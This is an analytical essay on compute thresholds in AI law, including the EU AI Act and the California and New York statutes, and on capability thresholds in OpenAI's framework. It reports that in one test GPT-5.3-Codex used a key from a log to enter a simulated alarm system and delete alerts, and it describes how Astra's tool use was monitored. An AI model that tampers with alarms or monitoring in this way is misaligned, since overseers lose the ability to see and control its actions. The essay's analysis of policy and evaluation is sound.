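| Rule | Threshold | Main duties above it | State in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
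| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce risks, report incidents | In force, and enforceable since August 2026 |
| US executive order (2023) | 10²⁶ | Tell the federal government about training and safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents | In force since January 2026 |
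| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | 10²⁶ | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The date for New York comes from Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). In both states, the heaviest duties also depend on the company's revenue.

Illinois passed its own law in 2026. A year earlier, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) described a bill before the Illinois legislature that would require developers to publish safety protocols and undergo annual outside audits. Newsom had requested the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed the earlier Californian bill.

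President Biden's order also covered computing clusters that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second and had very fast internal connections. Running at full speed, such a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in less than 12 days. So the government could have learned about a computer capable of training a model above the threshold even if nobody had yet planned such a model.

A developer in the EU may try to avoid the duties that apply above the compute threshold by showing that its model is harmless. A developer in California cannot, because any general-purpose model above the state's threshold is a "frontier model" by definition.

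### Calculating training compute

A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it, and its training tokens are the short pieces of text, often words or parts of words, from which it learns. For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

Training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For every token, the computer multiplies a value by each parameter and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per parameter. It then works backwards to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more.

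Two examples, the same sizes as Llama models that Meta released in 2024, fall on opposite sides of the EU compute threshold.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Share of the EU line | Share of the American line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 63% | 6% |
| 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 380% | 38% |

EU law would presume that the larger model poses a systemic risk, but California law would not count it as a frontier model. The smaller model could cross the EU threshold with the same number of parameters if its developer trained it on 24 trillion tokens.

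A developer can also estimate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the operations each one performs per second and by the length of the run. If 16,000 chips each performed 400 trillion useful operations per second, they would reach 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations in about 69 days. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study for the Commission's research centre, Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI and computing, and three co-authors suggest that regulators could check a developer's figure by seeing whether the two methods agree.

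Deciding which computation to count is harder, and the total depends partly on an administrator's choices. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page, which gives the legislators' reasoning, includes computation used to improve a model before its release, such as fine-tuning it or using another model to generate training data. If the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model used 4 × 10²⁴ operations to generate data for it, the total would rise to 1.03 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025) recommends counting all computation that contributes directly to adjusting the released model's parameters, with stated exceptions.

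### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Leonie Koessler had made the main case for compute thresholds a year earlier, in a 2024 paper also called *Training Compute Thresholds*. They argued that compute was the most suitable measure for finding general-purpose models that deserve closer scrutiny, but they did not think compute alone should determine which safeguards a model needs.

Bommasani and colleagues base their case partly on timing. They point out that a developer can estimate compute before training, but learns how a model performs in tests only after building it, and how it affects the public only after release. A regulator who wants developers to take care over training data cannot wait for test results or evidence of public effects. A company that knows early that a law will apply to it also has more time to prepare.

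Compute is also easier to measure than danger. Engineers have fairly well-established methods for counting operations, but experts still disagree about which tests of dangerous capabilities to trust. And because compute is expensive, a threshold puts the duties mainly on companies with the money to comply.

Defenders add that outsiders can check how much compute a developer used. A company that rents out computers could confirm the figure without seeing the developer's data or code. So far this is mostly a possibility. Ansari finds that the EU and the former US rules both relied on figures reported by developers, with no independent technical check. Cloud companies already collect suitable records for billing, but each has records only for its own customers, and a developer may use its own computers. Bommasani and colleagues warn that when companies alone decided whether an earlier New York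 rule on AI applied to them, many concluded that it did not.

The first-filter argument does not depend on compute measuring risk accurately. If developers release 1,000 models in a year and evaluators have time to study 20, someone has to choose the 20. Compute is worth using if it is a better basis for that choice than the available alternatives. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025) takes roughly this approach when it recommends using thresholds to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models. It does not recommend using them to track a fixed level of ability, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less compute.

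Experts are more doubtful about compute thresholds than about other kinds. In autumn 2024, Schuett and colleagues asked 166 specialists to rate their agreement with various statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Statement about compute thresholds | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| They should not determine on their own whether a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| Companies that exceed one should carry out further risk assessments | 0.97 |
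| They should identify systems that need further scrutiny | 0.68 |
| Some thresholds should use training compute | 0.28 |
| There should be a single compute threshold | −0.53 |

The statement that some thresholds should use compute divided the specialists more than any other in the survey. Respondents from private companies leaned slightly against using compute to select systems for scrutiny (−0.17), while everyone else favoured it (0.79). This difference may reflect self-interest or experience of building models, but the survey cannot show which. The specialists were not a random sample, and some did not answer every question.

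Schuett and colleagues also ran a public consultation with 45 participants. Nineteen mentioned that compute thresholds allow models to be assessed before development and release, but 25 called compute an imperfect proxy for risk. Twenty-six wanted compute thresholds to complement other kinds of threshold, and only three thought compute was enough on its own. Most critics and supporters could therefore accept a compute threshold that led only to a closer look. Bommasani and colleagues largely agree but sound less enthusiastic. They write that if governments use compute thresholds at all, they may work best as a cheap first filter.

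### The same order of events as Castel's

The European procedure follows the same order as Castel's predetection, from a recorded factor to an alert and then an examination. The company calculates the model's training compute, notifies the Commission and evaluates the model, although nobody has found anything wrong with it. The procedure can also start earlier than GAMIN did, since a company may have to notify the Commission before the model is fully trained, while GAMIN flagged children only after they were born.

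The AI Act's compute threshold fits Castel's first claim, that a risk no longer depends on a particular danger in a particular case. It fits his second claim, that the target is a combination of factors, less well, because the threshold uses only one factor. The Act also differs from his account in how officials learn about a case. Under the Act, the company measures its own compute and reports itself, whereas in Castel's account officials search records that others made for another purpose.

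Compute also differs from a risk factor such as a mother's age, which may be associated with difficulties for her child without causing them. Compute helps make a model capable, so it is a better guide to capability than most social data are to a child's future. But while a mother cannot change her age, a developer chooses how much compute to use and can aim for a total just below the threshold.

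Castel expected specialists to assess people and leave the treatment to others, but *Article 55* requires the company that built the model to evaluate it and then reduce the risks it finds.

### No record of how often selected models cause harm

The EU threshold is based on two claims: models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and the most capable models pose systemic risks. The first is well supported. Researchers have repeatedly found that a model's performance improves fairly predictably with more compute and data, although nobody knows how long this will continue. For the second, Recital 111 simply states that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities".

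That may well be true. A model that cannot find weaknesses in computer networks cannot help anyone exploit them. But a regulator still does not know how often models above the threshold cause serious harm, or whether they do so more often than models below it. Nobody can give a rate of harm for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations the way a prison psychologist can give a reoffending rate for people with a certain score. Schuett and colleagues note that critics have pointed to the lack of evidence behind existing compute thresholds, and that it is also often unclear why a given level of capability is considered dangerous.

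GAMIN's managers apparently had no such figures either, but they could have collected them, since illness and family difficulties were common enough to count. There may be almost no catastrophes involving AI to count. If 30 comparable models had crossed the compute threshold without causing a catastrophe, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as one in ten.

It is unclear what regulators should count. Of two models trained with the same amount of compute, one might have 100 users and the other 100 million, and a harm might depend on one person's request or on software that someone else attached to the model. Regulators can learn from incident reports what can go wrong, but not how many similar models or uses caused no harm.

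The Act's reporting rules will only partly fill this gap, because Article 55 requires incident reports only for models with systemic risk. A regulator could learn how many of those models had caused reported harm, but would have no comparable reports for general-purpose models below the threshold. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that developers report harmful events and that users be able to report them too. These reports could allow a better comparison if they covered models of every size, but Bommasani and colleagues admit that companies often fail to report even when the law requires it. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor that collects news stories about AI incidents, but journalists probably pay more attention to famous models, many of which are the largest.

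In the meantime, the Commission has no harm rate to use when it revises the threshold. Article 51 requires it to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example when algorithms or hardware improve. Such amendments would help keep the threshold near the most advanced models, but would not show that it was in the right place to prevent harm.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, treat the missing data as a reason to rely on compute. They argue that engineers can estimate the risk of flying from past accidents and known faults, but that AI may fail in ways nobody has thought of, and that tests can look only for dangers someone has imagined. A compute limit could still prevent an unforeseen failure if that failure requires a very large model. This is a fair argument for caution, but it does not establish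 where the limit should be, and they would set it partly using broad capability tests. They also want governments to stop training runs above the limit, so each false alarm would have far more serious consequences than an unnecessary evaluation.

### Could the threshold come from industrial safety?

In 1976, a chemical plant near the Italian town of Seveso released a cloud containing highly toxic dioxin over the surrounding area. European governments responded with a law on major industrial accidents, which they have since replaced twice. Under the current version, the Seveso III Directive of 2012, a site's duties depend on how many tonnes of each dangerous substance it may hold.

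A site with 10 tonnes of chlorine must notify the authorities and adopt a policy for preventing major accidents. At 25 tonnes, it must also write a safety report and prepare an emergency plan. For ammonia, which is less toxic, the limits are 50 and 200 tonnes. A site that stays under the limit for each substance can still be covered, because officials divide each quantity by its limit and add the results. A site with six tonnes of chlorine and 30 tonnes of ammonia has 0.6 of the lower limit for each. The total of 1.2 is more than one, so the lower set of duties applies.

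This closely resembles the AI Act. In both, a company calculates a quantity, notifies the authorities if it exceeds a limit, assesses the danger, takes precautions and must report accidents. American environmental law works similarly. Bommasani and colleagues cite the Clean Air Act, which requires a permit for certain kinds of plant that could emit 100 tons of a regulated pollutant in a year, and for other kinds that could emit 250 tons. Applying these rules doesn't require psychiatrists, social workers or files on people's families.

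But a tonne of chlorine is dangerous in itself. Scientists know what dose is harmful, engineers can calculate how far a cloud would spread, and governments report major accidents to a shared European database. An arithmetic operation harms nobody, and the same 10²⁵ operations could produce an excellent model or a useless one. The EU's legislators seem to have recognised this difference, because the AI Act lets a developer argue that its model is an exception. Under the Seveso rules, exceeding the limit is enough to bring a site under the law. California's definition is closer to the Seveso rules here, since it doesn't allow developers to argue for an exception.

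There is no direct evidence that the drafters copied the Seveso rules. *Recital 111* justifies the threshold by the link between compute and capability and mentions neither chemical plants nor social services. The phrase "systemic risk" is also used in banking, and American law subjects banks with at least $250 billion in assets to extra scrutiny because the failure of a large bank could damage the whole economy. Galan and Schmidt's history of the Act in product safety law also suggests an industrial origin. Any of these is a more likely model for the threshold than French child welfare. Inspectors at a chlorine store also act on a recorded quantity before anything has gone wrong, so the fact that the AI Act and GAMIN share this sequence is poor evidence that the Act's threshold came from social administration.

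## What compute misses, and the criteria added to it

A limit on training compute is hard to keep in place because the amount of compute a dangerous model needs keeps changing. A limit on tonnes of chlorine doesn't have this problem, since a tonne will be as poisonous in ten years as it is today. The computer scientist Sara Hooker made this objection to compute limits in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She called the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and, in another line that Ansari quotes, described fixed thresholds as "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Later critics, who regularly cite her, expect compute thresholds to miss some dangerous models and flag some harmless ones.

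### Better algorithms and distillation

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations, for instance by changing their internal design. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives estimates of this reduction that range from threefold to sixtyfold each year. If training a model with a dangerous ability takes 10²⁵ operations today, in two years it would take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ at the slowest rate and 2.8 × 10²¹ at the fastest. A regulator who wanted to keep catching such models would have to lower the threshold, but would not know whether to divide it by nine or by 3,600. *The Closing Window* warns that governing AI through compute would probably stop being feasible if a single consumer graphics chip were ever enough to train such a model.

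Heim and Koessler reply in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that this is ordinary progress, not evasion, because at any moment a developer who cuts compute to stay under the threshold gets a weaker model. That is true of a developer who has to start from scratch, but many developers don't have to.

In distillation, a developer has a large model answer many questions and trains a small model to reproduce the answers. The small model learns from finished solutions, so it can acquire much of the large model's ability with far less computation. For example, a model with 400 billion parameters needs about 8 × 10²³ operations to write a trillion tokens, at two operations per parameter for each token. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on that text takes another 4.8 × 10²². The total is less than 9 per cent of the EU threshold. Recital 111 of the AI Act counts the computation used to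 generate the data, but does not list the computation used to train the large model.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), the Carnegie Endowment paper that objected to judging only the model, raises a harder case. A company might use a model above the compute threshold to discover a more efficient design, then use that design to train a new model below the threshold. Legislators could give the second model the same status as the first, but they would also have to decide whether that rule applies if human researchers did half the work. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such questions have answers, but expect different US states to choose different ones.

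### Computation at the time of use

A model can also perform better without further training if its user lets it compute for longer. Suppose a model breaks into a practice computer network in one attempt out of ten. If someone runs it 20 times and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 per cent. Repeated attempts help when the user can recognise a success, as a hacker can. Developers have also trained models to reason at length before they answer, and these models usually do better the longer they reason.

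OpenAI introduced this second method in September 2024 with a model called o1 and a smaller version, o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that o1-mini could beat many frontier models of the time at coding and mathematics, though its training compute almost certainly fell below the American threshold of 10²⁶. They rely partly on a Microsoft paper that put o1-mini at about 100 billion parameters, a figure that may have been published by accident and may be wrong. If it is right, reaching 10²⁶ would have taken some 167 trillion tokens of training data, which is implausible. Reaching the European threshold of 10²⁵ would have taken only about 17 trillion, close to what Meta used for its models that year. So o1-mini is good evidence that the American threshold can miss a capable model, but not that the European one can.

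Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, found no duty based on computation at the time of use in the AI Act, the revoked American order or Britain's emerging code of practice, which is not law. He suggests that an ability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers once might take only 10²⁴ in one that computes for longer. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from an experiment.

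Ansari still considers compute thresholds useful for picking out models at the training stage, but wants other controls once people are using them. He rated 20 possible mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or restricting use. For 15 of them, at least one major provider already runs the underlying technology commercially. A second person independently rated seven of the 20 and gave the same rating to five. The ratings apply only if the company running the model cooperates, and Ansari found no mechanism adequate against a capable state that did not cooperate. Checking each request would also intrude on users' privacy in a way that counting a developer's training operations does not.

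Regulators could also lose some of their warning time. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), they could follow the race to train ever-larger models by tracking scarce chips and electricity, and roughly predict a planned model's abilities. They have no comparable early sign that a company is about to improve a model by giving it more computing time to answer.

### Harm from small and narrow models

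*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) provides the fullest evidence on harmful uses of small models. Puri, a researcher at RAND, collected test results for more than 5,000 openly available language models and averaged each model's scores on six tests. The model size needed to average 35 per cent fell about tenfold in a year. The best model scored only 52 per cent, and Puri admits that developers may tune their models to do well on such tests.

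He then estimated how much computing power four kinds of campaign would need: fraudulent emails to a company's staff, phone scams using cloned voices, fake nude images, and political posts from automated accounts. He based the scale of each on real events, using for the political campaign the network of 13,000 automated accounts that posted about 65,000 messages around the Brexit referendum. He measured how many operations small models need to produce text, images and speech, then varied the assumptions many times to get a range of estimates. Consumer hardware could handle nearly all the campaigns. Ten older data-centre chips, available second-hand for a few thousand dollars, would have supplied more computing power than even his highest estimates required.

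Puri measured the computation needed to run models, whereas the AI Act's threshold concerns training. But he considered only models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, and even a 30-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens would use about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a quarter of the EU threshold. He also assumed that such models are good enough to carry out the campaigns, which he concedes is not fully proven, though other studies he cites make it plausible. In one, people spotted faked faces only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

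Some harmful programs aren't general-purpose models. DeepNude, released in 2019, turned photographs of clothed people into fake nudes using a variant of a small image model, and people downloaded it more than 95,000 times in its first week. The AI Act's threshold applies only to general-purpose models, so it wouldn't cover a program like this, however much compute its developer used. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defends the link between compute and capability only "for a given type of AI model".

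Lowering the threshold to catch small models would also affect many harmless ones. To include a model with 7 billion parameters trained on two trillion tokens, the EU would have to cut its threshold more than a hundredfold. Puri makes a similar point about limits on the computing power people can obtain. He estimates that a single protein study used enough computation to generate hundreds of millions of synthetic images or words, so a limit low enough to stop the campaigns would also stop such research.

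He goes too far in claiming that every ordinary task he studied needs more computation than every campaign. In his own table, a day of transcription at a small call centre takes 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ operations. Writing 65,000 posts of 75 tokens each with a 7-billion-parameter model would take about 7 × 10¹⁶, hundreds of times more. A limit between those figures would block the posts and allow the transcription, but it would also block the biologists' work.

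Fraud and fake nudes do serious damage, but legislators did not design compute thresholds to prevent them, and much of this conduct is already illegal. They count as misses only if one expects a compute threshold to deal with every harm from AI. A small model that helped someone make a deadly pathogen would be a clear miss. Puri raises that possibility, but his study doesn't show that any model under 30 billion parameters can provide such help.

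### Ordinary models above a fixed line

False alarms become more likely as computation gets cheaper. In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that renting the chips for a training run of 10²⁵ operations, the EU threshold, would cost about $7 million, and for a run of 10²⁶ about $70 million. They reported that the computation a dollar buys doubles roughly every 2.1 years. If that continued, a run at the EU threshold would cost $700,000 in about seven years, which many universities and modest firms could afford.

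Whether those later models would be false alarms depends on what makes a model dangerous. With better algorithms, a model trained with 10²⁵ operations in 2031 should be much more capable than one trained with the same amount in 2024. If the danger comes from a fixed ability, such as guiding a novice through making a weapon, the 2031 model is more worrying. But it may be harmless if the danger comes from being ahead of everyone's defences, because companies and governments will have had years to prepare.

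The same choice determines which way a regulator should move the threshold. Suppose better algorithms cut the compute needed for any given ability to a third each year, while the largest training runs grow fourfold. After two years, a regulator tracking a fixed ability would have lowered a threshold of 10²⁵ to 1.1 × 10²⁴, and a regulator tracking the most advanced models would have raised it to 1.6 × 10²⁶, which is 144 times as high. Almost everyone in this debate recommends revising the threshold regularly, but even with regular revision a single threshold cannot track both.

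### How far a first filter can tolerate these errors

In their reply to Hooker, Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a "very crude proxy for risk". More compute tends to reduce a model's errors in predicting text, models with fewer errors tend to have more abilities, and more abilities tend to mean more risk, but these relationships are all imprecise. They think Hooker overlooked that the threshold only picks out models for a closer look, so it need not measure risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) takes the same position and adds that compute should not feed directly into high-stakes decisions.

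This deals well with false alarms. If a harmless model crosses the line, its developer runs some tests and writes some reports, and the tests can show that it needs no further safeguards. It deals much less well with missed cases, because a dangerous model below the line never gets the closer look. GAMIN had the same weakness with children who had no priority card. Hooker and her critics therefore disagree mainly about how many dangerous models lie below the line, and neither side has a count.

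Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, sorts researchers into three groups: some favour compute thresholds if governments design them well, some would avoid them altogether, and some would use them only alongside measures more closely tied to risk.

### The mixed criteria of Annex XIII

The AI Act already contains a version of the third approach. When the Commission considers designating a model as a systemic risk, it can use other criteria listed in Annex XIII as well as compute.

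| Criterion in Annex XIII | When it can be known | Which missed cases it might catch |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters, amount of data, and the cost, time or energy of training | Before or during training | Few, because these mostly rise and fall with compute |
| Kinds of input and output, such as text, images or sound | Before training | General-purpose models of a type that needs less compute |
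| Results of benchmarks and other evaluations | After training | Small models made capable by distillation or better algorithms |
| Number of users, with 10,000 registered business users as one marker of wide reach | After release | A modest model on which many firms depend |

Benchmark results could also reflect computation during use, if testers let the model work for as long as a determined user would. But information on the criteria that add most to the compute measure becomes available only after the developer has trained or released the model. Somebody also has to notice a small model before the Commission can consider it.

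Annex XIII fits Castel's second claim better than the compute threshold does, because it combines facts as different as the size of a data set and the number of customers. But it gives no weights or formula, so Commission officials have to judge what the facts together imply about a particular model, much as a psychologist does with the 20 factors of the HCR-20.

In their advice to California, Bommasani and colleagues conclude that training compute "should not be used alone". They would choose a measure to suit each law's purpose. To spare start-ups, legislators could exempt firms with few employees or little revenue. To prevent misuse, they could select models by how well they perform at tasks such as finding weaknesses in software. To prevent widespread disruption, they could count users, though a developer that lets anyone download its model may not know how many people use it. Bommasani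 and colleagues also want regulators to be able to replace a measure entirely, as well as change its threshold.

### Selecting companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to companies instead of individual models. Their sample clause covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. The law would cover everything such a company did, including the release of a small model like o1-mini. It would also cover risks that no measurement of a model can reveal, such as lax protection of valuable algorithms or failure to vet staff who could sabotage the company's safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect frontier companies to change much more slowly than models, so legislators would not have to revise the rule as often.

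Ball and Ramakrishnan consider the objection that a company could divide its spending among subsidiaries, and answer that banking and labour law already have ways of treating related firms as one. They find it harder to answer the objection that dangerous abilities might spread to companies that spend far less, and admit that they have no very good solution for models behind the frontier. At the 2024 prices above, a developer could rent the chips for more than a hundred runs at the EU threshold and still spend less than $1 billion, though it would also have to pay for staff and experiments.

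Bommasani and colleagues warn against selecting developers by general measures of company size. The Chinese company DeepSeek was small but built highly influential models, while a huge firm in another industry might only be experimenting with AI. Counting only spending on AI research would exclude the huge firm but still miss a developer like DeepSeek. Revenue, which California and New York use to decide which developers bear their heaviest duties, seems a worse guide than research spending, since a new company with rich investors may sell almost nothing while it trains a very large model.

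A legislator can also combine the two approaches. Under one option that Ball and Ramakrishnan describe, training a single model with 10²⁶ operations would bring the whole company under the law, including its smaller models. A company that made only small models would still not be covered.

### Have the criteria multiplied?

Castel's fourth claim was that once officials think in terms of risk factors, the possible grounds for intervening multiply without limit. Legislators have added criteria to compute, but a law covers fewer models if they must meet an added criterion as well as the compute threshold, and can cover more only if meeting the added criterion is enough on its own.

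| Rule | What it used besides training compute | Effect on who is selected |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | At least $100 million in computing costs for training | Fewer models |
| EU AI Act | The other criteria in Annex XIII | Potentially more models |
| California and New York laws of 2025 | Company revenue, for the heaviest duties | Fewer companies with those duties |
| US executive order of 2023 | Capacity of computing clusters | More companies, until the order's revocation in 2025 |

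SB 1047 is the clearest example against Castel. Its critics complained that a fixed compute threshold would cover more and more ordinary models as computing became cheaper, so legislators amended the bill to add the cost test, using a second factor to limit the first. Annex XIII supports him better, since it gives the Commission several further grounds for acting against a model below the threshold. But it has been part of the Act since 2024, so it isn't evidence of a list that keeps growing, only of one that was long from the start.

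Scholars have proposed other criteria, including benchmark scores, number of users, research spending and computation at the time of use, but the legal thresholds that apply automatically still rely on training compute, sometimes with revenue. Meanwhile, more jurisdictions are passing laws. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for federal law from an American advocacy group, counts three states that have passed laws requiring safety frameworks. A developer may therefore answer to more authorities even though none of them has introduced a new factor.

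Nobody appears to have published a count of regulated developers over time. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimated in 2025 that five to ten American firms were building frontier systems, but they were not counting the firms covered by any law. The number of regulated developers has probably grown, because the EU has kept its threshold at 10²⁵ while training runs have become larger and cheaper. This growth would not confirm Castel's claim, since a single unchanged factor can select more cases as more developers reach it.

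Castel's argument would be weaker if officials removed factors because they predicted badly. So far, only the criteria in the American order have disappeared, and that was because a new president revoked the order. But regulators could hardly have dropped a factor for predicting badly, since they had no record of harm to check its predictions against.

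## How capability thresholds are tested and applied

AI companies also have no record of catastrophes to check their criteria against, so they test what each model can do. By June 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published a safety framework. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, these frameworks focused on abilities such as cyberattack, helping to make biological weapons and acting autonomously.

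OpenAI published its definitions, tests and results for two models in 2026, so outsiders can follow those classifications from start to finish. The classifications share features with both dangerousness and risk factors, as Castel describes them. Evaluators examine one model and ascribe a quality to it, as a psychiatrist did when judging a patient dangerous. But the company defines that quality, and at least some of its consequences, before the model exists.

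### Defining the harmful ability

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). It concerns only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Each kind of ability has two thresholds.

| | High | Critical |
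|---|---|---|
| General meaning | The model makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous | The model creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent |
| Cybersecurity | It removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | It finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
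| Biology | It gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat | It enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human help |
| What follows | Safeguards before release | Safeguards during development as well, and a halt until OpenAI has specified adequate ones |

Castel's administrators also decided which dangers they wanted to prevent before looking for cases. His claim that the grounds for intervening multiply without limit applies less well to capability thresholds. In 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion, which did not meet its definition of severe harm, from its main list. It also abolished two lower levels, "low" and "medium", that had not affected its decisions in practice. It named five other abilities for further study, some of which could later join the list.

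OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally capable model without comparable ones. It must first conclude that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk and announce the change, and it must remain more protective than the other developer. A critic objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, so the policy "isn't much of a commitment".

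### Testing GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and carrying out long tasks on a computer. To choose tests for the High threshold in cybersecurity, the company looked at incidents that had caused severe harm. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that every incident had required three skills, and OpenAI matched a test to each skill.

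| Skill | Test | Result | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting serious flaws | Professional "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden code | About the same as the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex | Planning and running a realistic campaign |
| Working consistently | 34 challenges using real flaws in web applications, with three attempts at each | 90%, against 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex | Flaws in operating systems |
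| Carrying out a whole attack | 15 simulated networks, with 16 attempts at each | At least one success in 12 networks, against 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex | Defenders who might notice and interrupt, and the clutter of a real network |

OpenAI studied only incidents that caused severe harm, so it could learn what attackers had needed but not how often people with all three skills cause such harm. Estimating that rate would also require a count of people who had the skills and did not cause severe harm. The three skills are therefore requirements for an attack more than risk factors in Castel's sense.

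A model can also pass the simulated networks without succeeding reliably. A model with a 5 per cent chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in 16 attempts 56 per cent of the time. Allowing repeated attempts is a sensible way to find out what a model can do at its best, but a real attacker may get only one attempt before somebody notices.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests. OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it did not work consistently enough. If that judgement rested on the web applications alone, the two models fell on opposite sides of the threshold because of a difference of about three successes in 102 attempts, which could easily be chance. The difference was bigger on the simulated networks.

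The evaluators also read records of what the model had done, which brought their work closer to a psychiatrist's examination. In one network, the model had to avoid setting off alarms. It set off too many, then found a key in a log file, used it to enter the alarm system and deleted the alerts. The test's builders had not intended this to be possible. After they closed the gap, the model kept trying similar methods without success. An official who saw only a pass or fail for each network would not have known that the model had tampered with the alarm system.

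### Treating a model as High without proof

OpenAI considers a model that fails any of the three tests to be below the High capability threshold. It does not take passing all three as proof that a model has reached the threshold, because real targets are harder than the simulated ones. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the threshold, but treated the model as High because it could not rule this out.

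Some outside evidence pointed the other way. Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models, tested GPT-5.3-Codex on a set of realistic multi-stage attacks, and the model completed none of them. OpenAI still applied the safeguards. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations, tracked suspicious accounts and restricted some users' access.

The qualification soon disappeared in public. Fortune (2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, calling GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". His description turned a decision about how to handle the model into a claim about its capability. The doctors who wrote in 1874 that harmless patients might become dangerous tomorrow did something similar when they treated their own doubt about the future as a reason to see danger in the patient.

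Extra monitoring is easier to defend than confinement in an asylum because it is far less of a burden, so it makes sense at a much lower probability of harm. People affected by a false alarm can also complain more effectively. A security researcher whose legitimate work is repeatedly interrupted can tell the company, whereas a confined patient had little hope of persuading anyone that he was harmless.

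OpenAI also took precautions for models it had not yet tested. In December 2025 it said it was planning as though each new model could reach the High capability level in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Its models' score on one capture-the-flag exercise had risen from 27 per cent in August to 76 per cent in November, and it expected the trend to continue. This is much closer to the management of risk that Castel described, because a model's place in a series was enough to prompt precautions.

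A model's family can also count in its favour. Under the framework, if OpenAI distils or adjusts a model it has already judged to be below High, the new version normally needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to think its abilities have grown significantly. For these versions, the company relies mainly on the parent model's record.

### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

Six months after releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI reached the same kind of verdict at the higher level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level. At the time, OpenAI had a few days of internal test results and some expert assessments.

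For a Critical model, the framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. In practice, OpenAI paused Astra projects that did not meet stricter security requirements and let the others continue. It also required monitoring whenever Astra used tools. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the monitoring systems were meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If they detected a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could show within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The company estimated that monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computation as the activity being monitored. It had separately paused some training for two weeks after a July incident in which other models broke into another company's systems.

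It is hard to say whether this was the halt that OpenAI had promised, because the framework left the Critical standard undefined. In April 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a companion document explaining how its practices fitted Californian and European rules, but kept the framework as the foundation for those practices. It was still rewriting the framework in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had therefore set the category in advance, but seems to have decided much of what should follow from it once it had a model to apply it to.

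On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) dropped the phrase "cannot rule out" and concluded that the model met the Critical threshold. This time the company had direct demonstrations as well as test scores. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and asked it to find and exploit unknown flaws. They supervised for safety but could not offer ideas. Astra had a working attack after 29 hours, though against a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and needed another 12 hours to adapt it to the official release. In a separate trial, Astra started from an ordinary user's account and gained full control of a well-defended operating system in less than 12 hours.

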